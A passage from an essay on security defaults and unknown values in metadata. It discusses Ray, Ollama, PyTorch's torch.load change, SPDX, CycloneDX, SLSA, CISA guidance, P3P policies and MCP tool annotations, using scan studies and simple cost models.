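An operator can still run Ray 2.61 without authentication by setting `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled`. Ray then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it. Anyscale still tells users in the documentation not to rely on tokens alone when a cluster is on the internet, which is the sound part of its original argument.

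A supplier that knows where its software will run can set strict defaults. Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform, which runs Ray clusters for customers, enforces network isolation and authentication for them by default. Red Hat controls the platform, so it doesn't have to guess what surrounds the cluster. The argument that suppliers don't know where their software will run is therefore a reason to let whoever knows the most choose the default, and that party may well choose a strict one.

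### How many operators come back to tighten the settings?

Permissive defaults depend on operators returning to change them. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines. Ollama has no built-in authentication. This does little harm in the ordinary installation, which accepts connections only from the same computer. But the standard recipe for running Ollama in Docker, a system for packaging software, accepts connections from other machines too, and tutorials routinely tell users to make the ordinary installation do the same. Without a firewall, either setup can put the server on the public internet.

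Xu and colleagues scanned the entire IPv4 address space, the older and still widely used set of internet addresses, every day from February 14, 2025 to February 13, 2026, though three days of data were missing. They tried the port that Ollama uses and asked each server that answered for its version and list of models. Over the year, 152,137 addresses answered, on average 13,254 a day. The daily number rose from 10,473 at the start to 16,059 at the end. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and 10.3% appeared on 90 or more.

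An address isn't the same as a machine, and the scan can't show whether a default, a tutorial or a deliberate choice opened a server. It does show that operators seldom updated the servers that stayed open. For each of five known flaws, Xu and colleagues identified the addresses running an affected version and rechecked them on the last day. Between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded, and 30% to 65% had disappeared. Some of the missing addresses may belong to operators who tightened their settings, since a secured server stops answering the scan. Others had shut down or changed address.

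Warning each operator would have limited effect, because an average of 775 new addresses appeared every day. Xu and colleagues expect it would help more if the software's developers set safer defaults and hosting companies sent alerts. Ten hosting companies accounted for 46.69% of the exposure, counting each address once for every day it answered.

Other counts of exposed AI software vary widely. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, reports that the scanning company Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. The most common product was the automation platform n8n, with 113,926 servers. That was more than twice as many as the agent assistant OpenClaw, which therefore had fewer than 57,000. Yet *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw instances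 on the internet in late March.

Oligo's figure for Ray needs the same caution. It is higher than the 164,088 servers that Censys counted for all AI-related software a month earlier, though Censys may have covered different products. The year of daily scans is the most reliable of these measurements because the method is public and the same every day. Censys notes that an exposed server isn't necessarily vulnerable.

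A rough calculation shows how much depends on the operators. Let *e* be the share of installations that strangers can reach, and *L* the average loss at such an installation if it is unprotected. Let *t* be the share of operators of these exposed installations who would tighten a permissive default, and *u* the share who would switch off a strict one. Let *K* be the cost of setting up the strict version, which applies to every installation.

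The permissive default has an expected loss of *e*(1 − *t*)*L* per installation, and the strict one costs *K* + *euL*. The strict default is cheaper when

*e*(1 − *t* − *u*)*L* > *K*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that strangers can reach 5% of installations, an unprotected one loses 10,000 dollars on average, and creating and copying a token takes 30 dollars' worth of time. If half of the exposed operators would tighten a permissive default and a quarter would switch off a strict one, the strict default protects 75% of exposed installations and the permissive default protects 50%. The strict default therefore avoids 0.05 × 0.25 × 10,000 = 125 dollars of losses per installation, at a cost of 30 dollars. The permissive default is better only if the share who would tighten it (*t*) and the share who would switch off the strict one (*u*) add up to more than 94%.

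If strangers can reach only one installation in a thousand, the strict default prevents at most 10 dollars in losses and is never worth its 30-dollar cost. Programs that accept connections only from their own computer are usually in this position, although the browser attack on Ray shows that *e* isn't zero even there. A permissive default may also be better for Google's filters, because a strict setting can spoil a working application and the worst content stays blocked either way.

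The supplier doesn't know *e* exactly but can influence it. Ollama's ordinary installation keeps *e* low by refusing outside connections. A supplier could leave authentication off in that configuration and require it as soon as somebody opens the program to other machines. The student on the laptop could then work without authentication, while the server in the data centre would still require it.

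### PyTorch reverses a default

PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, had a permissive default in `torch.load`, the function that opens saved model files. These files used pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions to run code, so someone who opened a model from the internet could unknowingly run a stranger's program. Users had to turn on a stricter mode, `weights_only=True`, which accepts only a model's numbers and a short list of approved object types.

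PyTorch made strict mode the default in version 2.6, after warning of the change since version 2.4. The developer mikaylagawarecki justified the change in *BC-Breaking Change* by saying that pickle is inherently unsafe and citing an attack on training at ByteDance that used tampered model files.

Ordinary files of model weights still load as before. Files that contain a whole model object now fail to load until the user approves the types of object inside. So do many files that include arrays from NumPy, a common Python library for numerical work. In *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, a user on the PyTorch forum had approved one NumPy function but still couldn't open the trained model. Supporters of permissive defaults were therefore right that a stricter default breaks working systems, even after two versions that warned of the change.

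The error message at least explains that the default has changed. It adds that setting `weights_only` to `False` will probably work, but that users should do this only if they trust the file's source. Many people in a hurry presumably make that change. Other software can also bypass the new default. According to Rapid7, PyTorch Lightning, a library built on PyTorch with its own version numbers, still loaded files without the strict setting in versions up to 2.6.0.

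PyTorch's strict mode had a flaw until version 2.10.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) records that a malicious file could corrupt memory, and possibly run code, even with `weights_only=True`. Anyscale's worry about a facade of security was therefore reasonable, because people who fully trusted the setting would have opened files they should have avoided. But the old default was a much greater risk than this fixable bug, because it let any pickle file run code by design.

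The change also makes accepted risks easier to find. A programmer who wants the permissive behaviour from `torch.load` now has to write `weights_only=False`, and a reviewer can search for those words and ask why they are there. Under the old default, the programmer could get the same behaviour by leaving the setting out, whether or not anyone had considered where the file came from.

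## The case for saying 'unknown' and supplying no value

`torch.load` has to open a file or refuse it, so PyTorch's developers had to choose a default. A record such as a model card needs no default, because nothing happens when a question is left open. A program that later acts on the card can decide then how careful to be. Supporters of the third view would therefore mark every unanswered question in a record as unknown rather than invent a value, whether cautious or permissive.

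In the billing agent's manifest, the generator would write `network_access: unknown`. The head of security could still treat the agent as if it were online, while a student trying it out on a laptop might not care. A cautious `true` would have hidden that an engineer still had a question to answer. People can also count unknowns, so a dashboard that shows forty projects with unknown test results gives somebody a list of work to do, which it would not if those fields were green or red by default.

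Critics doubt that people will use the "unknown" option properly. Some expect people to make something up when they have to fill in a field, others expect them to write "unknown" everywhere if they are allowed to, and both have happened.

### NONE and NOASSERTION

SPDX, the standard for bills of materials, has two reserved words for a field with no ordinary value. A person who enters `NONE` when preparing a file is claiming that no value exists. Under SPDX's *Individual* entry for the word, preparers should use it only if they have sufficient evidence. `NOASSERTION` means the preparer makes no assertion about the field.

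A draft of SPDX 3 from the standards body OMG applies the values `NONE` and `NOASSERTION` to copyright notices. `NONE` means that a package contains no copyright notice, so a person or tool must have searched it. `NOASSERTION` means that the preparer tried to find out but could not reach a reasonable conclusion, did not try, or chose not to say.

In place of the billing agent's empty list of limitations, `NONE` would mean that a proper search had found nothing, so a preparer without test results could not justify using it. `NOASSERTION` would be honest but not very informative, because evaluators who tested the agent for three weeks with inconclusive results would write the same word as evaluators who never started.

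The health-record codes for empty allergy lists distinguish several of these cases, whereas in SPDX any explanation goes in a comment. OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0* says preparers "may" explain why they make no assertion about a licence, but "should" explain when the licence they have concluded applies differs from the one the package declares.

### Why SPDX stopped requiring the word

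SPDX used to require `NOASSERTION` in licence fields that had no value. According to SPDX's *Annex I Differences from previous editions (Informative)*, version 2.3 made several of these fields optional. SPDX's *Response to CISA SBOM Minimum Elements Draft* (2025) explains that the community had found the mandatory statements unhelpful and redundant. For example, if a bill of materials listed 2,000 packages with three licence fields each, a tool with no licence data would have had to write `NOASSERTION` 6,000 times.

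Since version 2.3 of the standard, a missing "concluded licence" field has meant the same as `NOASSERTION`. This still fits the third view, because the standard supplies no licence. The change also loses little information, since `NOASSERTION` already covered cases where nobody had tried to determine the licence.

The change does make the file easier to misread. Anyone who sees `NOASSERTION` can tell that the preparer is making no claim, but a reader who sees a gap has to know SPDX's rule, and so does the programmer whose software reads the file. The explicit word is most useful in fields where people tend to take a blank as good news. A company lawyer who finds no licence will probably look for one, but a dashboard may show a green status when the "can delete data" field is blank.

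### Yes, no and no assertion about personal data

SPDX's field for sensitive personal information covers two questions: whether such information was used in training, and whether it could come up when the model is running. The field is `yes` if either is true, so an honest `no` needs evidence on both. Its third value is `noAssertion`. Suppose the company with the billing agent adapted another developer's model and doesn't know what was in the original training data. If the field covered only training, `noAssertion` would be right. But the agent reads customers' addresses, which SPDX gives as an example of sensitive information, so the correct value is `yes`. A reader then can't tell that the contents of the original training data are unknown. A designer who wants to preserve such unknowns has to ask the two questions separately, with the same three values for each.

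### Is the list complete?

A list can contain only correct entries and still omit something important. Under CISA's 2026 guidance, the recipient of a bill of materials should be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw doesn't affect them if the bill doesn't list the faulty component. That conclusion is safe only if the list is complete, so the recipient needs to know whether anyone claims it is.

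CycloneDX's *Component Compositions* describes a part of the file where the author can state this. CycloneDX version 1.6 offers ten values.

| Value | What it means |
|---|---|
| `complete` | The author knows of nothing further to list |
| `incomplete` | More items exist |
| Six narrower kinds of `incomplete` | The list covers only one group, such as open-source components from other suppliers |
| `unknown` | The list may or may not be complete, usually after a best effort to find out |
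| `not_specified` | Nobody has stated whether the list is complete |

The default is `not_specified`, which makes no claim about the list. Because `unknown` is a separate value, an author who searched without a clear result can record that, which `NOASSERTION` alone doesn't allow. A poorly written generator could still write `unknown` or even `complete` into every file.

Each statement covers only the items it names, not the parts inside them. An example in CycloneDX's *Component Assembly Compositions* marks the contents of one library as `complete` and those of another as `unknown`. Someone looking for a faulty component could rule out the first library if they trust the author, but would have to ask about the second.

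CycloneDX does not always use a neutral default. If an author lists a product version under a vulnerability without a status, the status defaults to `affected`. This follows the cautious view, and it seems reasonable here because the author has already put the version in the part of the file meant for affected products.

SLSA, a framework for securing the way software is built, had optional true-or-false flags in version 0.2 of its build records. They marked whether the record was complete for the build's parameters, its environment and its materials, such as source code and tools. A list counted as incomplete unless its flag was `true`, so forgetting a flag could not make a list look complete. If the list of materials was empty and its flag was `true`, the build service was claiming that there were no materials to list. Without that flag, an empty list did little to show whether there were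 any.

SLSA's sample record for GitLab, a platform that builds software, uses a `true` flag to mark the parameters as complete. The record lists the name of every variable but replaces all the values with empty strings to avoid leaking secrets. A reader can't distinguish a withheld value from one that was empty.

Version 1.0 dropped the completeness flags. According to SLSA, completeness is now implicit in the identity of the build platform, and the platform's documentation should describe how complete and accurate the fields are. SLSA also advises platforms to leave out any value that is the same for every build, which would often include a completeness flag that the platform writes automatically. One considered statement from the platform's operators is probably more useful than the same flag repeated in every record.

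But readers now have to find that statement, and the record doesn't show whether an empty list of dependencies means "none" or "not recorded". Even at its highest level, SLSA version 1.0 requires only a best effort at listing dependencies. SLSA also postponed its requirement for hermetic builds, which are sealed off from outside sources. Blocking network access had been the usual basis for claiming that a list of materials was complete.

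### Known unknowns in the US guidance

When the US government first set out minimum elements for software inventories in 2021, it included "known unknowns". FOSSA's *CISA releases 2026 minimum SBOM elements* explains that the term applied when an author had not listed all of a product's dependencies. In a draft revision published in August 2025, CISA also told authors to say when they didn't know a component's licence.

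The SPDX project objected that October. It recalled its own experience with mandatory statements and wanted licences removed from the minimum elements altogether, because people who make inventories for security purposes might pass on poor licensing information if required to supply it. If licences stayed, it suggested that CISA let readers treat a missing licence as "no assertion". The project also acknowledged that SPDX had no way to declare a known unknown, though it could add one to its terms for completeness.

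CISA kept the licence field and the instruction in the final text of July 2026. It also replaced "known unknowns" with a broader rule that if required information is missing from any field, the author should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. Authors should have a process for answering questions about security-related information they have redacted. Recipients may treat an inventory as incomplete if its author withholds essential data about components.

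An SPDX file that contains only `NOASSERTION` doesn't satisfy this rule, because the term can mean either that the author doesn't know or that the author chose not to say. The author would have to add an explanation.

CISA's distinction is useful, but it gives a supplier with an embarrassing component a reason to write "unknown", because the guidance attaches a consequence to withholding information and none to not knowing it. CISA does point out that recipients can learn something about the author, as well as the software, from unknowns. If a supplier can't name half of its own components, its customers can learn a good deal from that, but only if they count the unknowns.

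### What websites did when a blank cost them something

The strongest evidence that people invent answers comes from web privacy. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard published in 2002, let sites describe their privacy practices in a form browsers could read. A site could send its cookies with a *compact policy*, a string of short codes such as `NID` for "collects no identifiable data".

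Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these codes to filter cookies. By default, it rejected third-party cookies (those from a site other than the one the user was visiting) if they came without a compact policy or if the codes described practices it classed as unsatisfactory. It ignored codes it didn't recognise and didn't check whether required codes were missing or contradicted each other. A website's administrator could therefore get blocked cookies accepted by pasting in almost any string.

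In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and wrote software to check them for invalid, missing and conflicting codes. They found errors on 11,176 sites, or 34%. The figure falls to 24% when counted by domain, because some companies ran many sites with the same faulty policy. Internet Explorer's default setting would have accepted 98% of the faulty policies.

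Most of the sites came from the stored results of a privacy search engine, so they were not a random sample of the web. But the software could detect only errors of form, not whether a policy matched what the site did, so the share of false policies was probably higher than 34%.

More than half of the faulty policies lacked required codes, and under P3P's rules those omissions counted as claims. The codes state what a site does, so leaving out every code for a type of data implies that the site collects no data of that type. Facebook's entire compact policy was at one point the meaningless code `HONK`. A year later it was `DSP LAW`, which concerns only how the company resolves privacy disputes, and therefore implied that Facebook collected no data with its cookie.

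Leon and colleagues noticed that thousands of sites had identical policies. Using a search engine, they traced two of the most common policies to published advice on stopping Internet Explorer from blocking cookies.

| | Microsoft's support site | A post on the O'Reilly blog |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended codes | `CAO PSA OUR` | `NOI ADM DEV PSAi COM NAV OUR OTRo STP IND DEM` |
| Sites using exactly these codes | 2,756 | 4,360 |
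| Of these, sites with the full policy that P3P also requires | 31 | 12 |
| Errors of form | No codes for the type of data or how long the site keeps it | None |

Together the two strings account for 21% of the sample. The O'Reilly string is more worrying because it passed every automated test. Leon and colleagues manually checked 30 of the sites that used it. They found no ordinary privacy policy on 15 of them, and the policies on the other 15 didn't match the codes. Many administrators had evidently published a detailed statement about their data practices without considering whether it was true.

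A proposal from P3P's early days helps answer whether a code for "unknown" would have prevented this. Ben Wright, a lawyer, suggested that sites send an acceptable compact policy plus an extra code that disclaimed it. Cranor (2002), who later worked on the study with Leon, objected that under P3P's rules an unrecognised code doesn't change what the others mean. The site would still be making a statement about its privacy practices.

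An official "unknown" code would have let administrators answer more honestly, but Internet Explorer would presumably have blocked the cookies of any site that used it, as it did for sites with no policy. Administrators would then have had the same reason to copy a string that the browser accepted. P3P therefore supports the objection that people invent answers, at least when admitting ignorance is penalized and nobody checks. Privacy regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had not acted against any company over a deceptive machine-readable policy.

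Since December 2020, Apple has required developers who submit a new app or an update to its App Store to fill in a privacy label stating what data the app collects. Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, opened 1,687 apps from the German store and recorded what they sent without interacting with them. At least 276 of the apps, or 16%, transmitted data that their labels did not declare. The true figure is probably higher, since most apps send more data once somebody uses them.

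The recordings don't show how many of these developers lied and how many guessed. A developer who builds another company's advertising code into an app may not know what that code collects, but must complete the label before releasing an update.

### When everyone writes "unknown"

But if writing "unknown" has no consequences, people have little reason to write anything else. Hugging Face's model card template is full of "More Information Needed", which is honest but gives a reader nothing to act on. Often the answer would have been easy to find. In dw763j's comparison of inventory generators, about 90% of the software projects contained licences, yet the tools identified only a minority of them. A reader who finds 500 unknowns in a file can't tell which would take a minute to resolve and which would take a month of testing, so most readers will probably ignore them all.

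Both objections depend on what it costs to say "unknown". Let *F* be the cost of finding the true answer and *U* the cost of admitting that it is unknown. Let *q* be the probability that somebody catches an invented answer, and *P* the penalty for it. A person who cares only about cost picks the cheapest of *F*, *U* and *qP*. They will write "unknown" when

*U* < *F* and *U* < *qP*.

"Unknown" works as intended if *U* is greater than the effort of looking up an easy answer but less than the expected penalty for making one up.

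Suppose finding out whether the billing agent can reach the internet costs $10 in time, finishing its evaluations costs $5,000, and the penalty for an invented answer is also $5,000.

| Cost of saying "unknown" | Chance of catching an invented answer | Network access | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dollars | 10% | Writes "unknown" | Writes "unknown" |
| 100 dollars | 10% | Finds out | Writes "unknown" |
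| 100 dollars | 1% | Finds out | Invents an answer |
| 2,000 dollars | 10% | Finds out | Invents an answer |

In the first row, "unknown" has become a filler, as it did for the licences that the inventory tools failed to identify. The last row resembles P3P, where leaving a blank led to blocked cookies, although the chance of a penalty there was far below 10%. The engineer answers the easy question and admits ignorance on the hard one only in the second row.

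Real people are not this calculating. Many would never invent a test result, and others would copy one from a template without thinking of it as inventing anything. But the table suggests that a company that adds an "unknown" option also has to make it mildly inconvenient to choose and check some of the answers that look complete.

The extra work of entering "unknown" should help the reader. The most obvious requirement is a reason, because the reader's next step depends on it. If nobody has run the tests, the reader can ask for them. If the tests were inconclusive, asking again is pointless, and if the supplier is withholding the results, the reader may be able to negotiate access. Giving a reason also takes the engineer a little time, which discourages entering "unknown" when the answer is easy to look up.

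An unknown also needs an owner, a person or team who has agreed to answer questions about it and, where possible, resolve it. CISA's process for questions about redacted information partly meets this need. The owner's name has to come from the people concerned, because a name filled in by default would repeat the mistake of `approved_by: safety-team`.

Finally, something should depend on the answer. For the billing agent, the entry might look like this:

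```
evaluations_complete: unknown
reason: refund tests not started
owner: payments team, accepted 3 March
until_resolved: may not issue refunds
```

The agent can still answer questions about bills, so the engineer isn't tempted to write `true` to get the project running. But the payments team will eventually want the refund feature, so it has a reason to run the tests. If the whole agent were banned instead, the company would be close to the situation in the last row of the table. The same restriction should apply if a supplier withholds its results. Otherwise the supplier would choose whichever word brought the lighter restriction.

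A generator can write part of such an entry without creating a default claim. It can safely include "Tests not started" because that is true of every new project, though somebody has to update it once testing begins. Only the people who ran the tests can write "Tests inconclusive," because it describes work they did.

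## Does a filled-in field show that anyone decided?

All three views assume that somebody chose the value in a filled-in field. A cautious client drops its precautions when a tool is marked "read-only", and a dashboard that counts unknowns leaves that field out. An operator looking for permissive settings to tighten will probably skip it too. If software filled in the value, they are all relying on a judgment that nobody made.

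The four MCP hints are a good place to check how often this might happen, because anyone can request a public server's list of tools and read the values.

### What publishers declare about their tools

For their census of MCP tools, Trofimov and Novikov copied the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, in July 2026. It contained 18,688 different servers, of which 9,234 offered a remote address. They sent each of these 9,234 servers the standard request to list its tools, but did not call any tools. Nearly half of those servers failed to connect. The 98,291 tools in the census came from the 4,838 servers that returned at least one.

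Most of the 74.0% of tools that have at least one hint come from one publisher, Pipeworx. It runs 1,274 of the servers, publishes 45.0% of all the tools, and sets all four hints on every tool it publishes, so the 74.0% figure doesn't show that publishers in general are diligent.

| | All 98,291 tools | The 54,064 tools from other publishers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
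| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Destructive hint set, but the tool is read-only | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| Destructive hint set, and the tool is not read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive, and not read-only | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The fourth row is the most common combination in the census. Without Pipeworx, its share drops to 7.3%, and the most common combination is no hints.

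A read-only tool can't destroy anything, so `destructiveHint` doesn't apply to it. The field is filled in for 65.8% of all tools, but it is both filled in and applicable for only 12.9%, a figure that hardly depends on Pipeworx. Counting every filled-in field would therefore overstate the number of useful answers about destructiveness by a factor of about five.

Trofimov and Novikov say they don't attribute the values to the intentions of whoever entered them. They are right to be cautious even about Pipeworx, whose labels look more mechanical than anyone else's.

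### One publisher's labels

Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists 35 tools on Pipeworx's calendar server. According to Glama's *Google_calendar*, only five of them relate to calendars. The other 30 are general tools for jobs such as comparing companies' accounts or researching a bet on the prediction market Polymarket. Pipeworx's servers average 35 tools each, so if this one is typical, most of the publisher's 44,227 tools are copies of the same 30 or so.

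A copied label can still reflect a real judgment. If somebody at Pipeworx once checked that the company-comparison tool only reads data, the label is equally reliable on every server it was copied to, because the tool is the same.

The census shows some sign of this. Subtracting the other publishers' tools from the total leaves about 1,300 that Pipeworx declares destructive. Glama's *Gmail* lists one of these, `forget`, which deletes something an agent stored earlier. The calendar server has a `forget` tool as well. If all 1,274 servers include a copy, that tool accounts for nearly all of Pipeworx's destructive labels, and the census probably counted one correct decision more than a thousand times.

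Other labels are harder to interpret. Pipeworx has a tool that queries language models about a brand, and Glama shows it with the most common combination of hints. A user who supplies a personal key for Anthropic's models pays for each call. A client that relied on "idempotent" might resend the request after a dropped connection, and the user would pay twice. Perhaps somebody considered this and decided that a charge didn't count as an effect, or perhaps the tool got the same four values as its neighbours. In its review of the tool, Glama accepts these values as fact and writes that they "already indicate safe, read-only, idempotent behavior".

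### Servers that run on the user's own computer

The census left out servers that people install themselves, since listing their tools would have meant running the publishers' code. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) did run such code, for 400 servers drawn at random from the 7,258 active ones that run locally and come from npm, a download site for JavaScript packages. Afsar tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Only 195 started. Of the rest, 150 failed to start properly, 53 needed credentials and two were no longer available.

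The working servers offered 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of them had no hints. One server had no tools. Of the other 194 servers, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. In an earlier run, Afsar found four servers that annotated only some of their tools, so partial annotation probably exists but is rare.

That pattern suggests that whether a server has hints is settled once for all its tools. If authors decided tool by tool, they would sometimes be unsure about one tool and leave it blank, or add a tool later and forget the hints. A careful author may have gone through the entire list, but a kit or a shared setting could also have filled in the hints.

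Trofimov and Novikov found that 76.7% of servers with several tools and at least one hint use more than one combination of values, which means that a person or a rule is distinguishing between tools. This figure includes Pipeworx, though. If `forget` gives each Pipeworx server a second combination, the share among other publishers must be lower.

Pipeworx also explains most of the difference between the two samples. The census covered remote servers, including Pipeworx's, while Afsar sampled only local ones. In the full census, 26.0% of tools had no hints, almost 33 percentage points below Afsar's figure. Without Pipeworx, the gap shrinks to less than 12 points.

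Chance could account for much of what remains. One of Afsar's servers has 300 tools, and because servers annotate all their tools or none, that server alone could shift the result by nearly 11 points. The number of servers is therefore a better guide to the sample's precision than the number of tools. Sixty-three percent of servers had no hints, with a margin of error of about seven points.

Studies of well-known servers find hints on a larger share of tools. Afsar ran the same test on 24 hand-picked servers, including the protocol's reference servers and popular community ones, and found that only 41.5% of tools had no hints. By contrast, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools, or 17.5%. No single percentage describes MCP as a whole, so a quoted figure means little unless the sample is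 named.

All 1,856 of those tools had a name, a description and a definition of their inputs, the three fields the study treats as required. Afsar found no serious error in the input definitions of any of the 2,766 tools. An agent needs that definition to call a tool, so a developer who gets it wrong usually finds out quickly, whereas a tool still works when a hint is missing or wrong.

### How software kits produce the values

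The Harvard library ToolUniverse falls back to "read-only" and "not destructive", the opposite of the Model Context Protocol's cautious defaults. Two inactive lines, kept for future use, would also reverse the other two defaults by treating tools as idempotent and closed to the outside world.

The programmers did make exceptions. Tools that run Python code get "not read-only" and "destructive". Tools that combine other tools get "not read-only" but "not destructive", with a comment that they "may modify state". A combination that included a deletion would still get "not destructive" unless its own entry overrode that value.

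There are no other exceptions. The notes on setting an exception use a type called `AgenticTool` as their example, but the code contains no exception for that type. Such a tool gets "read-only" unless somebody has written something else in its own entry. The programmers may well have considered these tools and found the fallback suitable, but they may also never have got round to them, and a client receives the same hint in either case.

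StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software, has the author declare one or more effects for each action instead of setting the hints directly. The software then works out the hints from those effects (*MCP Tool Annotations*, 2026).

| Hint | StackOne's rule |
|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | `true` if every effect is `read` or `search` |
| `destructiveHint` | `true` if any effect is `delete` |
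| `openWorldHint` | Always `true`, because every action calls an outside service |
| `idempotentHint` | Never worked out automatically |

This is clearly better than a blanket fallback, because an author can more easily say whether an action deletes something than choose four flags, and the hints are then based on what the author said about that particular action. But labelling an action `write` or `execute` isn't quite the same as deciding whether it is destructive. An action that replaces a customer's address counts as `write`, so it gets `destructiveHint: false`, although the old address is gone. An `execute` action such as a database query doesn't get `true` either, though some queries can wipe a table. StackOne lets authors correct the hints by hand, but this helps only if they notice the problem.

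The field in the table's last row gives the best evidence that a person made a decision. StackOne leaves `idempotentHint` empty until an author sets it, because it decided that software couldn't reliably guess whether an action is safe to repeat. If a StackOne tool has a value for this field, a person presumably chose it.

Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases, assigned values tool by tool. This was slower, but it at least gave someone a chance to think about each tool.

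The same values can come from different processes. Materialize, a database company, defines one constant that labels a tool read-only, non-destructive and idempotent, and applies it to all its MCP tools. That is a good judgment if none of the tools can change anything, but the published labels would look the same if a developer had marked every tool safe without checking.

Kits can also hide an author's omissions. In PraisonAI, a kit for building agents, an author can set two of the hints and the kit will publish all four. Even a census that counts omissions separately from `false` would then miss the two hints the author left out.

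A blank doesn't show that somebody neglected the question either. *MCP plugin*, a feature request for the content-management system Payload, points out that the plugin generates tools but has no option for setting their hints, so even an author who had thought carefully about each tool would have published blanks. Developers at Appwrite, which provides ready-made back-end services for apps, derived most hints from the verbs in tool names but deliberately left `destructiveHint` unset on one tool. That tool is used to call other tools, so neither true nor false would always be right. Under the specification, a client should treat the blank as a warning, which seems right here.

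A filled-in field is good evidence that someone made a decision only if software couldn't have filled it in on its own. To tell, for most MCP tools, a reader would have to know which development kit the author used and how that version behaved.

### What a "safe" label is worth

A small calculation shows how much a template can dilute the judgments that people do make. Let *d* be the share of authors who decide on a value, and *s* the share of those who choose "safe". Let *t* be the share of the remaining authors whose template writes "safe" for them. Among all the "safe" labels, the proportion that somebody decided is

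*ds* / (*ds* + (1 − *d*)*t*).

Suppose 100 tools have one author each. Twenty authors decide on a label, and 12 of them choose "safe". A template fills in "safe" for the other 80. Only 12 of the 92 "safe" labels, or about 13%, reflect a decision.

The other eight authors chose "not safe". The template never fills in that value, so a reader can be sure that a person entered it. The next table compares this template with two others.

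| What the template writes | "Safe" labels | Of these, decided | "Not safe" labels | Of these, decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 92 | 12 (13%) | 8 | 8 (100%) |
| "Not safe" | 12 | 12 (100%) | 88 | 8 (9%) |
| Nothing | 12 | 12 (100%) | 8 | 8 (100%) |

This gives supporters of cautious defaults another argument. When the default is cautious, an author has to write "safe" deliberately, so the value is some evidence that the author checked. A permissive template fills in "safe" for every tool, so readers can no longer tell which tools' authors checked. Clients that follow MCP's cautious defaults are affected too, because they apply those defaults only to blank fields, and the template leaves none blank.

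When the field starts empty, either answer shows that somebody decided. The cautious template marks tools as dangerous by default, so readers can't distinguish the eight that somebody knows to be dangerous from the 80 that nobody considered.

The calculation can also show how much more likely a tool is to be safe if it has a "safe" label. Assume that the authors who decided were right, and that the other tools are similar to theirs. Then 60 of the 100 tools are safe, so a reader who ignores the labels should give any tool a 60% chance of being safe. Under the permissive template, all 60 safe tools are labelled "safe", but so are 32 others. A tool with the label therefore has a 65% chance of being safe (60 out of 92), which is only five percentage points higher.

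With the same template, 62.5% of authors must decide before half of the "safe" labels reflect a decision. If a reader doesn't know which template was used, a "safe" label is slightly better evidence of a decision, because some templates leave the field blank. If half of the undecided authors use a template that writes "safe" and the other half use one that writes nothing, the share of "safe" labels that reflect a decision rises from 13% to 23%.

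These inputs are invented, and the census can't replace them with real ones. Outside Pipeworx, 52.8% of tools have at least one hint, so authors decided on a value and published it for at most that share of tools. The true share could be zero, because software could have written every value.

Users who already know that most of a collection's tools only read data learn nothing from a blanket "read-only" label. If 95% of the tools only read data, the label is right 95% of the time whether or not anyone thought about it, and a defender of ToolUniverse could argue that this accuracy is what matters. But users need the label to identify the other 5%, and the labels on those tools are all wrong unless somebody has made an exception for them.

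### Checking what publishers say against the code

Researchers can check whether a published value is true, even though the value doesn't show whether anyone chose it. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the text that an agent reads when it selects a tool. They compared the names, input definitions and descriptions of 19,200 tools, from 2,214 servers written in Python, with the code that runs when an agent calls each tool.

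A language model compared the text with the code. Because such models tend to give the answer a question's wording suggests, Shi and colleagues asked it twice, once whether the text and code agreed and once whether they disagreed. If the two answers conflicted, the model weighed the reasons for each and gave a final verdict.

It found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.93%, and at least one mismatch on 35% of the servers. The most common fault was a description that overstated what the code could do, which accounted for 35.4% of cases. About a quarter of the cases involved an undeclared side effect, such as changing stored data or sending information to an outside service.

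The true number of mismatches is probably somewhat higher. Human reviewers checked 200 tools that the model had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Eight of the flagged tools had no mismatch, and five of the passed tools had one. The model passed more than 15,000 tools, so if the same error rates held across the whole collection, it would have missed nearly 400 cases, and the total would be around 2,200.

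Some of the findings point to templates and defaults as a source of faults. On servers with more than one mismatch, 66% of the faulty tools had the most common kind of fault on their server. Shi and colleagues suggest that shared code templates, habits and documentation styles may spread the same fault from tool to tool. In one of their examples, a tool's description offers local weather forecasts but its code looks up exchange rates. Weather tools are a common example in programming tutorials, so the description may be left over from a copied file.

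Another 2,170 tools had no description. The Python kit can take the description from the docstring, a note that programmers write at the top of a function, and Shi and colleagues suspect that some developers don't realise this. The agent gets a blank description if there is no docstring. Otherwise, its main guide to what the tool does is a note that the programmer may have written for other programmers.

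The study did not cover the four hints. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 5.4% of destructive tools are labeled "read-only" or "not destructive" and have no confirmation step of their own. The estimate rises to at least 10.6% when they include tools their first search missed.

Neither study can measure how common default claims are. Shi and colleagues deliberately counted mismatches whatever their cause, so their total includes lies, errors and outdated statements as well as default claims. Comparing text with code also misses every default that happens to be correct.

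## Do templates and generators improve safety documentation or only fill it?

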